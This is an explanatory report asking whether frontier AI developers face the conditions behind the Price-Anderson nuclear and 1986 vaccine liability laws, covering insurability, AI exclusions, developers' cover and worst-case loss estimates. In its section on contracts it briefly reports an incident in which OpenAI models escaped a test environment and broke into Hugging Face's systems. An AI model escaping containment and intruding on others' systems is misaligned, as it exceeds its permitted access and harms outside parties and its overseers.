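# Do frontier AI developers face the conditions that produced the nuclear and vaccine liability bargains?

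## What were the nuclear and vaccine liability bargains, and what produced them?

A liability bargain is a law that limits the lawsuits an industry can face in return for something, such as obeying a regulator, paying into a compensation fund or continuing to supply its product. The US Congress has passed two well-known ones. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what nuclear power companies would have to pay after a reactor accident. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 required most vaccine injury claims to go through a federal compensation program before they could reach the ordinary courts. Both laws remain in force, and some people want to copy them, especially Price-Anderson, for frontier AI developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

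Congress offered this protection in both cases after companies made an exit threat, warning that they would stop supplying a product, or never start, unless the law limited their liability. The government wanted the products badly enough to take the threats seriously. Why a company would make such a threat depends on how much lawsuits can cost it and how well insurance can protect it from that cost.

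### Damages suits and liability insurance

In a damages suit, an injured person (the plaintiff) asks a court to make someone else (the defendant) pay for the injury. Ordinarily the plaintiff has to prove that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused the injury, and how much the injury cost. For some activities and products, the law imposes strict liability, which means the plaintiff must still prove the cause and the cost but not the carelessness. Product suits usually claim that the maker manufactured the particular item incorrectly, gave inadequate directions or warnings, or chose a defective design. In the United States, most of these rules are state law, so a product sold nationally is subject to many somewhat different sets of rules unless a federal law displaces them (preemption).

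In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), a US Supreme Court case about the 1986 vaccine law, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that suits over defective design compensate the injured and prompt companies to develop better designs. Damages suits in general have similar benefits. A liability shield, meaning any legal rule that blocks or limits suits against a class of defendants, reduces both benefits. If Congress wants to keep them, it has to find another way to compensate the injured and another way to press defendants to be careful.

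A firm that expects lawsuits normally buys liability insurance, paying a yearly premium to an insurer that agrees to cover damages up to a stated limit. If 1,000 firms each have a 1% yearly chance of losing a $1 million judgment, an insurer that covers them all should expect about ten judgments a year, or $10 million. It can break even by charging each firm $10,000 plus a share of the insurer's own costs. Each firm then has a known expense instead of a small chance of ruin. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026), a study of liability for AI harms that cross borders, similarly describes insurance as a way of turning scattered and uncertain harms into calculable ones that many parties share.

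The arithmetic works only if the insurer can roughly estimate the 1%, losses are mostly independent, and no single loss is larger than insurers can pay. The largest loss that insurers together are willing and able to cover is their insurance capacity. When insurers doubt their estimates, they can set a low limit or add a clause that removes the risk from the policy (an exclusion). Damages above the limit then come out of the firm's own assets. Once those run out, the firm is judgment-proof, meaning that a court can award more damages but nobody will collect them, so the excess doesn't make the firm more careful. Tran notes that private insurers may cover part of the loss from catastrophes such as nuclear accidents, but the state often has to back them.

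### The nuclear bargain

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress envisioned nuclear power as a government monopoly. Private companies worked as contractors, and the government often indemnified them, meaning it promised to pay any damages they owed. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under The Price-Anderson Act* (Brown 2021) traces the practice to the wartime Manhattan Project, whose contractors sought indemnities because they could not buy ordinary insurance against the hazards of nuclear material. Brown prepared the history for a group of nuclear contractors with an interest in keeping this protection, so its judgments warrant some caution, though its chronology warrants less.

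In 1954 Congress began letting private firms build, own and operate reactors under licenses from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The firms had no general indemnity for accidents. Insurers formed pools, in which many companies each covered part of the same policy, and the pools together offered about $60 million in coverage. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald et al., 2021), a draft report to Congress for the AEC's successor agency, identifies the lack of adequate insurance as a significant impediment to private nuclear power in those years.

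Congress also had an official estimate of how bad an accident could be. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had requested one as part of its work on the indemnity bill, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Brookhaven National Laboratory carried out the study, which the Atomic Energy Commission published in 1957 as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known by its report number, WASH-740. The analysts considered a typical power reactor of 500 thermal megawatts in a typical location and calculated the effects of the worst accident they thought possible, in which the reactor suddenly loses its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment fail. They estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage, according to the Environment & Society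 Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* and Time magazine, which adds that the study was full of careful qualifications. A 1965 update raised the estimates to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion.

The AEC polled experts on how likely such an accident was, and they put the probability in the range of one in a million per reactor per year. It also admitted, in a line that the American Nuclear Society quotes, that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of that probability. If the estimate was right, the expected cost of $7 billion in property damage was $7,000 per reactor per year, which any utility could easily have paid. The industry was held back because $60 million would cover less than 1% of the worst case and because nobody had a record of accidents to check the estimate against, not because of the expected cost.

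Utilities and equipment makers then testified before Congress in 1956 and 1957. In *Duke Power*, a 1978 challenge to the Act, the US Supreme Court summarized their testimony as a "categorical unwillingness" to take part in nuclear power without a guaranteed limit on liability. General Electric, which had a great deal of other business to lose, was among the companies that testified. These companies stood to gain from the limit and risked little by exaggerating. But they repeated their testimony at every renewal for half a century, and after four days of hearings in the 1970s, a trial court found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke Power, a utility in the Carolinas, would not finish or run its two plants without the Act.

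Under the law that Congress passed in September 1957, an operator had to carry the $60 million of private insurance, the federal government would pay the next $500 million, and liability stopped at the total of $560 million, a fixed limit known as a liability cap. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's executive director, had proposed the $500 million as a midpoint between companies that wanted unlimited indemnity and members of Congress who wanted none, so the number was a political compromise, not an estimate of damage. The $560 million would have paid for 8% of the property damage estimated in WASH-740. The law also protected suppliers by directing claims to the operator's insurance and indemnity no matter who was at fault, an arrangement known as channeling.

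In 1957 victims got little beyond the assurance that a fund would exist. From 1966, companies had to waive most of their legal defenses after a serious enough accident, so that a victim would need to show only the injury, its cost and its cause. In 1975 Congress started to replace the federal money with the industry's own by requiring every reactor owner to contribute after an accident at any reactor. By the time of *Duke Power*, the owners of 63 plants would cover $315 million of the $560 million, private insurers $140 million, and the government the remaining $105 million.

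In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978), the US Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson Act's cap on liability for nuclear accidents. The trial court had struck the Act down, finding that the cap bore no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged irresponsibility, and gave the public nothing in exchange. The Supreme Court accepted that Congress needed some limit to bring private companies into the industry. It also thought an assured fund, with a promise that Congress would act if the fund ran out, was a fair substitute for the right to sue a utility or parts maker whose money might soon be gone. On this reasoning, victims gave up less than it seemed, because the defendants could not have paid most of the damages from so large an accident.

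The system has since grown large. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now licenses reactors, and its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the current layers of coverage. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all 95 participating reactors owe up to about $158 million per reactor, or some $15 billion together. A court can trigger a 5% surcharge, which brings total coverage to about $16.3 billion per accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry is not liable for anything above that total. For large reactors, the federal indemnity has effectively disappeared. In 2024 Congress gave the authority to cover new reactors a 40-year extension, to the end of 2065, although the 2021 draft report had recommended ten years.

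The cover that private insurers provide per site has not grown in real terms in more than six decades. Arceneaux and colleagues convert the $560 million of 1957 to about $5 billion in 2019 dollars, and at that rate the original $60 million of private cover was worth more than $500 million. The growth came from the mutual pool of reactor owners, which did not exist in 1957 because there were hardly any reactors.

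The record makes it hard to tell whether the cap is generous, because no US accident has yet exhausted the private layer. The worst, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurance pools about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. But the owners' risk studies, which the NRC compiled for the 2021 draft, put the off-site economic cost of the most severe accidents between $6 billion and nearly $57 billion, depending on the plant. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put damages to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, at more than $90 billion. Because an accident could cost this much, critics call the cap a subsidy. Supporters answer that victims who had to rely on ordinary lawsuits might be paid later, or not at all.

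### The vaccine bargain

Insurers also refused to cover vaccine makers in 1976, when the federal government planned to vaccinate the whole country against a strain of swine influenza that officials feared would cause a pandemic. The makers would not supply the vaccine without cover, and in August Congress made the federal government the defendant in their place. This worked much like an indemnity for the makers. The program ended in December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among people who had received the shot. The resulting claims went to the government.

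That law covered a single emergency program. The suits that led to the 1986 Act concerned a routine vaccine, the combined shot against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP). Many parents blamed it for their children's disabilities and developmental delays. Plaintiffs filed only nine product-liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but by the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, as the US Supreme Court recounts in *Bruesewitz*.

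Drug companies facing these lawsuits had better places to invest than vaccines. The American Prospect (1991) reported that vaccines made up less than 4% of the $15 billion in annual US drug sales, while bringing a new one to market cost between $10 million and $100 million, with no assurance of approval. The number of firms selling vaccines in the United States fell from more than twenty around 1970 to three by 1991.

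Wyeth and Connaught, two of the three commercial makers of DTP vaccine, stopped distributing it in the second half of 1984, according to the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) notice *Diphtheria-Tetanus-Pertussis Vaccine Shortage*. That left only Lederle Laboratories, which then had production problems, and the CDC recommended that doctors delay booster shots so that infants could still get their first three doses. Wyeth and Connaught had left the open market and avoided the new legal exposure that came with it, but they had not yet stopped production. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported at the time that Wyeth was selling vaccine to Lederle at cost, and that both departing firms were still producing enough to meet existing government and hospital contracts.

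Lederle itself estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, but this was not the amount it expected to pay. According to the Pink Sheet, Lederle later reported spending $48 million on settlements over three years, which may be a better guide to its actual costs. That was a heavy burden for one vaccine, but far less than 200 times annual sales.

Lederle also stayed in the market and charged its customers for the legal risk. The Pink Sheet reported figures that the company's president gave a Senate hearing in March 1988. They imply that until the end of 1987 Lederle added $5.24 to the price of each dose to cover lawsuits. On January 1, 1988, it halved that surcharge to $2.62, but a new federal tax of $4.56 a dose took effect, and the price rose by about 25%. If those two changes explain the whole rise, a dose had previously cost a little under $8, about two-thirds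 of which covered legal risk.

By 1986, vaccine makers were leaving the market, and families with real injuries found it slow and expensive to win compensation. Congress responded with a no-fault program, in which nobody has to prove carelessness or a defect. An injured person files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and a special master normally has to decide it within 240 days. A published table lists the known side effects of each vaccine and how soon they should appear. If the injury is on the table and appeared in time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. For other injuries, the petitioner must prove that the vaccine was the cause. Awards cover medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, with $250,000 for a death, and are funded by a tax on each dose.

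A petitioner who dislikes the result can reject it and sue the maker, but the Act leaves far fewer grounds for a suit. A maker that followed federal rules is generally immune from punitive damages and from claims that it failed to warn. Makers are also not liable for side effects that were "unavoidable" in a properly made and labeled vaccine. The meaning of "unavoidable" was in dispute for 25 years. The parents of Hannah Bruesewitz, who began having seizures within a day of a DTP shot in 1992, lost in the compensation program and then sued over the vaccine's design. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that the Act preempts all design-defect claims. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, would have protected makers only where no feasible safer design existed, and doubted that federal agencies would push companies to improve their vaccines as lawsuits do. The majority replied partly by appealing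 to the bargain itself, arguing that taxing vaccines while leaving makers exposed to the most speculative kind of suit "would hardly coax manufacturers back into the market."

### The five conditions

Five conditions were present in some form before both laws. The fit is looser in some places than in others.

| Condition | Nuclear power, 1957 | Childhood vaccines, 1986 | Where the cases differ |
|---|---|---|---|
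| Insurers would not cover the risk | Pools offered about $60 million against a $7 billion worst case | Insurers refused the swine flu program in 1976; by the 1980s Lederle was charging customers for its own legal risk | The nuclear gap was one of capacity; for DTP the clearest evidence is the cost of suits |
| An estimated worst loss | WASH-740, an official study of one hypothetical accident | Lederle's own figure of 200 times annual sales | One huge event that had never happened, against many modest claims already in court |
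| Earnings small beside the legal exposure | Uncertain profits from an unproven technology | Under 4% of US drug sales | Nuclear firms hoped for a large future market; vaccine makers had a small existing one |
| A need the state had declared | The 1954 Act, which made private nuclear power national policy | Public vaccination programs, which fail if too few people take part | Congress wanted to start one industry and to keep the other going |
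| A regulator able to enforce the deal | AEC licensing of construction and operation | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licensing of products and factories | The AEC also had the job of promoting the industry it regulated |

The regulator matters because a liability shield weakens the pressure that lawsuits put on companies to be careful. The trial court in *Duke Power* objected that the cap on liability encouraged irresponsibility. The US Supreme Court replied that the cap left the many steps of licensing review unchanged, and that the utility itself would probably suffer the largest loss in an accident. The vaccine law ties the shield more closely to the rules. The FDA had more than 90 regulations on vaccine manufacture, including the plumbing and ventilation of each factory, and a maker that materially breaks one can lose its defense in court. The agency can also revoke the maker's license.

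Two cases cannot establish that all five conditions are necessary, especially when people remember both because they ended in a deal. Other industries have also won liability shields on different grounds. The table is more useful as a list of what each side had to believe before it would agree to a deal.

### A two-part test

The conditions lead to a bargain through two decisions, one by the maker and one by the state. Let V be what the maker expects to earn from the product before legal costs, L the legal losses it expects to bear itself, including whatever weight it gives to the chance of ruin, and A what the same money and staff would earn elsewhere. The maker prefers leaving to staying uninsured when V − L is less than A. The state then compares C, the harm and expense of granting a liability shield (unpaid victims, public money, less careful companies), with R, the harm and expense of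 replacing the maker or going without the product. It has reason to give way when C is less than R. Both inequalities have to hold, because the state need not grant a shield if the maker would stay without one or if it can cheaply find another supply.

Insurers' refusals to provide cover and a frightening estimate of the worst possible loss both raise L. Thin earnings lower V. A declared need for the product raises R because it rules out going without it. A strong regulator lowers C because it makes firms take some of the care that lawsuits would otherwise have induced.

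L also depends on what the firm owns. A company cannot lose more than its assets, so a small firm with only a reactor business might accept the risk, while General Electric would be risking all its other assets too. This suggests that the first companies to leave would be the ones the government most wanted to keep. Brown makes a similar point about the government's own nuclear work, where the alternatives to indemnity were to use federal employees or "judgment-proof" contractors who might be less competent. In the vaccine case, what else the firms could do with their resources probably mattered more, since Wyeth and Connaught could earn money on other products without being sued by 200 new plaintiffs a year.

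Lederle's decision to stay shows that a maker facing a large L can still remain in the market if it can raise V. Lederle was the last commercial seller of a vaccine that public health agencies wanted every child to have, so it could charge for the risk. Sotomayor suggested in *Bruesewitz* that demand for vaccines barely responds to price, which would let a maker raise its price without losing many sales. The majority dismissed this as unsupported speculation, but Lederle's surcharge seems to be some evidence for it.

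Brown notes that Finland, Germany, Japan and Switzerland put no limit on nuclear liability. All four have run commercial reactors under such laws, so a cap on what operators owe is not necessary everywhere. However, those countries do channel liability to the operator, which protects equipment suppliers, and suppliers were among the companies that refused most firmly in 1957.

Whether the government could have replaced private companies is less clear-cut than the usual accounts suggest. Defenders of Price-Anderson in *Duke Power* argued that without the Act the government would have built the reactors itself, so the neighbors who were suing could not blame the Act for the harm the plants did them. The US Supreme Court called this speculation and did not need to resolve it, but it was plausible, because nuclear energy had been a federal monopoly until 1954. Congress had decided that it did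 not want to return to that monopoly. Vaccines also had a public alternative, since Massachusetts and Michigan manufactured DTP vaccine for their own populations, according to the National Academies. Supplying the other 48 states that way would have required new factories and new licenses in the middle of a shortage. Congress concluded that it could not easily replace private companies, partly because of the delay in the vaccine case, and in good part because of political preference in the nuclear case.

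## Are insurers refusing to cover frontier AI developers?

Before the earlier bargains, insurers limited or refused cover for the producers themselves. In 1957 they would cover only a small part of the reactor companies' risk, and in 1976 they would cover none of the swine flu vaccine makers'. Most of the 2025 and 2026 news reports about insurers backing away from AI are instead about banks, hospitals and other businesses that use AI, whose insurers want to exclude it from their ordinary policies. A hospital that loses this cover may use less AI, but it doesn't make frontier models, so it can't threaten to stop. The closer comparison is therefore with how much cover AI developers can buy for themselves, and with whether any insurer would take on a catastrophe at any price.

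Developers can buy some insurance, but very little for companies of their size, and no insurer appears to sell them enough to cover a catastrophe. The shortage may not matter to them as much as it did to the reactor companies.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. A few are commercial or legal, such as whether customers can afford the premium. Most of the others concern the losses, such as whether an insurer can estimate them and could pay the largest one. Insurers also want customers who can't easily hide how risky they are.

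An insurer has to keep more money ready when losses can happen together than when they are independent. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms that each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million, independent losses would average $10 million a year in total and very rarely exceed $20 million. Suppose instead that all 1,000 firms rely on the same AI model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it costs every firm $1 million. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer would on average pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It now needs $1 billion ready instead of $20 million. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital alone costs $50 million a year, five times the expected claims. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly argues that available capital limits how much coverage insurers can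 offer, and that volatile losses use up more of that capital.

The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied Berliner's criteria to generative AI. It found that AI clearly fails three of them: the maximum possible loss is too large, the average loss is too large, and customers know too much that insurers don't. It offered these ratings as a basis for discussion, not as a final judgment. AI losses vary widely. A chatbot's false statement cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit. Car insurers can cover losses ranging from a scratched door to decades of nursing care because they have millions of past accidents to average. AI insurers have only a few years of lawsuits, which have little in common.

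The Geneva Association was mostly assessing businesses that use AI. Frontier developers are harder to insure in at least one respect, because there are too few of them for an insurer to average its losses over thousands, as was true of nuclear reactors in 1957. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers had to "price uncertainty rather than risk" because restricted releases and saturated public benchmarks had left them unable to evaluate frontier models.

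### Exclusions in ordinary business policies

Liability policies for American businesses often use standard wording, much of it written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. ISO introduced exclusions for generative AI in 2025. Its exclusion for commercial general liability policies, which mainly cover injuries and property damage that a business causes, took effect on January 1, 2026. More than 60 insurance groups have since asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG are among them. The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. In July, Verisk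 confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents, systems that act on their own.

The broadest exclusion, from the insurer W.R. Berkley, would apply to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could then lose cover for a claim just because the plaintiff mentioned AI in the complaint.

An approved filing, however, only gives the insurer the option to exclude AI. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Nobody has published a count of the policies that now exclude AI, and CSIS notes that no institution, including the Treasury Department's Federal Insurance Office, has compiled the state filings into a national overview.

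Most of the exposure is probably still in ordinary policies. A July 2026 study led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in "silent" cover, meaning policies that neither include nor exclude the risk (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). AIUC has a commercial interest in making conventional policies look inadequate, though the study's co-authors included people from insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI. A business can't be sure that silent cover will pay. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may be narrowing their cover by revising definitions, which customers are less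 likely to notice than an exclusion with AI in its title.

Some figures overstate how far insurers have retreated. The Geneva Association reproduced a grid, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate insurance. CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations, about 80%, as excluded. But a business needs only one policy to cover a given loss, and an employment policy would not be expected to pay for a patent claim even if AI were not involved. The grid still shows cover for bodily injury, property damage, privacy breaches and discrimination in hiring. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. It finds some losses expressly covered, some excluded, and some potentially covered because the policy does not mention AI.

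Insurers are also starting to sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re has offered one since 2018 that pays when a system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla, which works with syndicates at Lloyd's of London, covers errors and underperformance up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC covers up to $50 million. In June 2026 the insurer CFC wrote explicit AI coverage into seven of its product lines. These policies suit companies that use AI in a website chatbot or to screen mortgage applications, but they were not designed for the liabilities of developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

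Exclusions could still hurt developers by deterring their customers. CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. If so, the effect had not yet shown up strongly in sales by the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, after most of the reported approvals. That growth is weak evidence against such an effect, because exclusions take effect as policies are renewed, and CSIS expects the next round of renewals to be the first in which exclusions could be normal.

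### What developers can buy

*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, published by the Financial Times in October 2025, reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through Aon, though the figure is disputed. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had insurance in place and was evaluating other arrangements as it grew. Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on intangible assets, said the industry didn't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models. He said insurers couldn't afford a single mistake by a provider that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. His view is useful evidence because brokers like Aon earn money by arranging insurance and have little reason to say it can't be done.

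Even $300 million is less, after inflation, than insurers offered a reactor owner in 1957. The comparison is rough because many insurers pooled their money to cover reactors, whereas OpenAI's figure is what one company bought, and it might have been able to buy more at a price it didn't want to pay. Still, large companies can buy billions of dollars of cover for risks that insurers understand well, such as property damage, according to CSIS, while the most cover known for a frontier developer is in the hundreds of millions.

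Anthropic's experience with a large claim is limited evidence of whether insurers would cover an AI accident. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who sued over its use of pirated books. Its insurance did not pay the full amount, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The Financial Times had earlier reported that Anthropic was partly using its own funds, and EconoFact notes that the exact share is unclear. But insurers often refuse to pay for deliberate acts in any industry. AXA XL's AI cover, for example, pays when a company negligently fails to obtain the right to use material, but excludes intentional or grossly negligent conduct. An insurer that would not pay for the use of pirated books might therefore still cover an accident.

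Developers have used contracts to avoid some of the losses that insurers won't cover. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and CSIS describes Anthropic's terms as comparable. An important exception is copyright and similar claims, where the big developers promise to pay their customers' damages. Sellers reports that Anthropic has disclosed some indemnities with no upper limit. An indemnity moves a customer's legal risk onto the developer, whether or not the developer is insured for it.

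A contract also doesn't limit claims by people who never signed it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No contract with OpenAI covered the affected systems, so no 12-month limit applied. Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defenses, which OpenAI had not agreed to provide by the time CSIS wrote. The incident did little lasting harm, but most victims of a much worse one would presumably also have no contract with the developer.

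### Would anyone insure a catastrophe?

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its Form S-1, the document a company files with US securities regulators before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic also stated that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage," as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026).

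Anthropic's S-1 is weaker evidence than the testimony that reactor companies gave Congress. Companies list many things that might go wrong in an S-1's risk section, partly because investors can sue over a danger the company left out. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) calls such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate. Anthropic also wrote only that insurers "may" lack capacity. A developer's request for $10 billion of catastrophe cover, published with the insurers' replies, would be much more informative.

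But the warning fits what is known about insurers. Kalinich described the same problem from the seller's side, and nobody has reported a policy anywhere near $1 billion for a developer. The main dissenters are the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), who predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insuring AI liability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted." They argue that existing policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI, and that AI-specific insurance will grow as cyber insurance did, from a few small policies into a US business worth $16.6 billion.

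Cyber insurance is a good precedent for ordinary AI claims. Over about 20 years, insurers removed computer-related losses from general policies, sold small separate policies with low limits, and raised those limits once they had enough claims to learn from. Nuclear insurance is the better precedent for a catastrophe, and the private cover available for each reactor site has not grown in real terms since 1957. Insurers could survive thousands of data breaches and learn from them, but they can't learn that way from an accident that has never happened, or from one that would bankrupt them the first time. Abraham and Sharkey recommend analyzing different kinds of AI liability separately, so their argument could easily hold for chatbot defamation but fail for an AI-assisted pandemic.

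### Can policy bring insurers back?

CSIS argues that governments could reverse the retreat by supplying what insurers lack. It proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, run a database of AI incidents, with voluntary reports of routine failures and mandatory reports of severe ones in areas such as healthcare. State insurance commissioners would work together to narrow overbroad exclusions and require insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Governments would license independent organizations to inspect AI systems, so that insurers wouldn't have to rely on customers' own safety claims. CSIS also suggests a federal backstop for catastrophic losses beyond what the industry itself would cover.

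The inspection proposal deserves some extra scrutiny because the nonprofit Fathom both developed it and paid for the CSIS paper. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own inspectors will look for lenient ones, much as banks shopped for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the inspectors would need a public license, and that the Connecticut and Ohio versions bar inspectors' staff from owning shares in the companies they inspect. Those rules would help, but an inspector that depends on a few developers for its fees would still have a reason to please them.

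The proposals address some of the insurance problems much better than others. A database would help an insurer estimate how often a hospital's AI misreads a scan and what the mistake costs, but it would be of little use in estimating the risk of a disaster with no precedent. Inspections might lower the chance of a disaster without lowering its cost. So for a catastrophe, the CSIS plan relies mostly on the federal backstop, which puts the government in roughly the position it took in 1957.

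*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) focuses more on whether insurance would make developers careful. Trout works at AIUC, which might gain from laws requiring AI insurance, although AIUC did not fund the research. In Trout's account, an uninsured company that faces lawsuits should in theory take every precaution that is worth its cost. In practice it may take too few because it couldn't pay for the worst damage anyway, is racing rivals for customers, expects a government bailout, or has overconfident founders. Buying insurance can make this worse because the company no longer bears the whole loss (moral hazard), and higher coverage limits increase this effect. But an insurer with its own money at stake can also charge risky customers more, monitor them, refuse to cover unsafe practices, and pay for safety research. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh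 the moral hazard.

Trout expects the benefit to be greatest for catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer. Customers tend to abandon a product that injures them, so the seller already has a reason to fix it, but they put less pressure on a company whose product endangers strangers. However, insurance policies typically exclude these risks, so Trout proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes. The law would be designed to encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual (one owned by its customers).

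A single insurer would avoid a problem critics have found in cyber insurance, where insurers competed on price and required little of their customers. Covering large losses would be harder. A mutual's money comes mainly from its members, so Trout's plan resembles the reactor owners' pool, which spreads a loss over 95 reactors. But an AI mutual would have perhaps half a dozen large members, and an accident at one could reduce the value of all the others just when they had to pay.

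### Companies that can insure themselves

A company can also set aside its own money. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered using investors' funds to settle claims, or setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to cover its own risks. Google, Meta and Microsoft already use captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. OpenAI told the Financial Times in 2025 that it didn't have one. Unless a captive buys reinsurance, it adds no outside money. A large claim can empty it and leave the parent company to pay the rest. Trout's proposed law would not let developers meet the requirement with a pure captive.

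Self-insurance works better for these companies than it would have for a utility in 1957. Since premiums have to cover the expected claims anyway, the main financial benefit of insurance is protection from ruin. Under the earlier test, a maker leaves when V − L is less than A, and an insurer's refusal raises L mainly to the extent that the company fears ruin. A $5 billion judgment would destroy a company with $1 billion, but it would take less than 4% of the $131 billion in cash that Anthropic had on hand, by Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1. A $300 million policy, the size of OpenAI's, would add less than a quarter of 1% to what Anthropic could pay. Not all of the cash is spare, since Anthropic has also promised to buy about $800 billion of computing power, but the lack of such a policy is unlikely to decide whether it sells AI.

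Large companies have other reasons to buy insurance. Trout notes that they often want the insurer's help with handling claims and preventing losses. Business customers also commonly ask suppliers for proof of insurance, although frontier developers may be able to ignore these requests. CSIS reports that large customers accept liability terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are few developers to choose from.

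A lack of insurance mostly hurts other people when the damage from a catastrophe exceeds the developer's assets. A developer with $131 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage loses at most $131 billion. Insurance for the rest would pay victims who would otherwise get nothing, but would save the developer nothing. Victims and governments therefore have more reason than developers to want very high coverage limits, unless the law requires developers to buy that coverage.

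In 1957, the reactor companies refused to go ahead without catastrophe insurance. General Electric was wealthy, but it had other businesses to lose. Google is in a similar position today, since a large enough legal judgment over its AI could reach its search and advertising business. Anthropic has little besides AI to protect. So far, neither company has treated the lack of catastrophe insurance as a reason to stop. When Anthropic offered shares to investors, it told them that insurers might be unable to cover the worst case.

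## Has anyone put a credible number on the worst AI loss?

No insurer, risk modeler or government agency appears to have published a worst-case estimate for frontier AI comparable to WASH-740, the 1957 study of a reactor accident. The nearest figures are for other disasters, such as a cyberattack or a pandemic, or are round numbers that researchers chose to illustrate a point. AI therefore lacks one of the five conditions behind the nuclear and vaccine bargains, although a government could probably get a rough figure by asking for one.

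### What the number is for

With a worst-case figure, each side of a liability bargain knows roughly what it is agreeing to. Insurers that offered $60 million of cover against a $7 billion accident knew how much of the loss they were refusing to cover. Congress could see how much harm a cap might leave uncompensated or require the government to pay for. A $10 billion cap would cover all of a $5 billion disaster but only 1% of a $1 trillion one, so without an estimate nobody can tell how much compensation victims would lose under the cap.

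Leung and colleagues include a bounded maximum loss among their six criteria for an insurable risk. A policy limit caps the insurer's loss even when nobody knows the worst case, but the developer, the victims and the government still need an estimate of losses above that limit.

The estimate can be rough, as WASH-740's was. Even if the true property damage had been a tenth of its estimate, the private insurance available in 1957 would have covered less than 9% of it, and Congress would have faced much the same choice. It probably mattered more that a government body produced the figure and based it on a specific accident scenario whose assumptions others could dispute.

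### How a regulator sets the number for rocket launches

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches, routinely calculates a figure of this kind, called the maximum probable loss. The regulation, eCFR's *Part 440—Financial Responsibility* (2006), defines it as the largest dollar loss from injury or property damage that one can reasonably expect from the licensed activity. A loss counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in ten million for harm to the public, or at least one in 100,000 for harm to government property and personnel.

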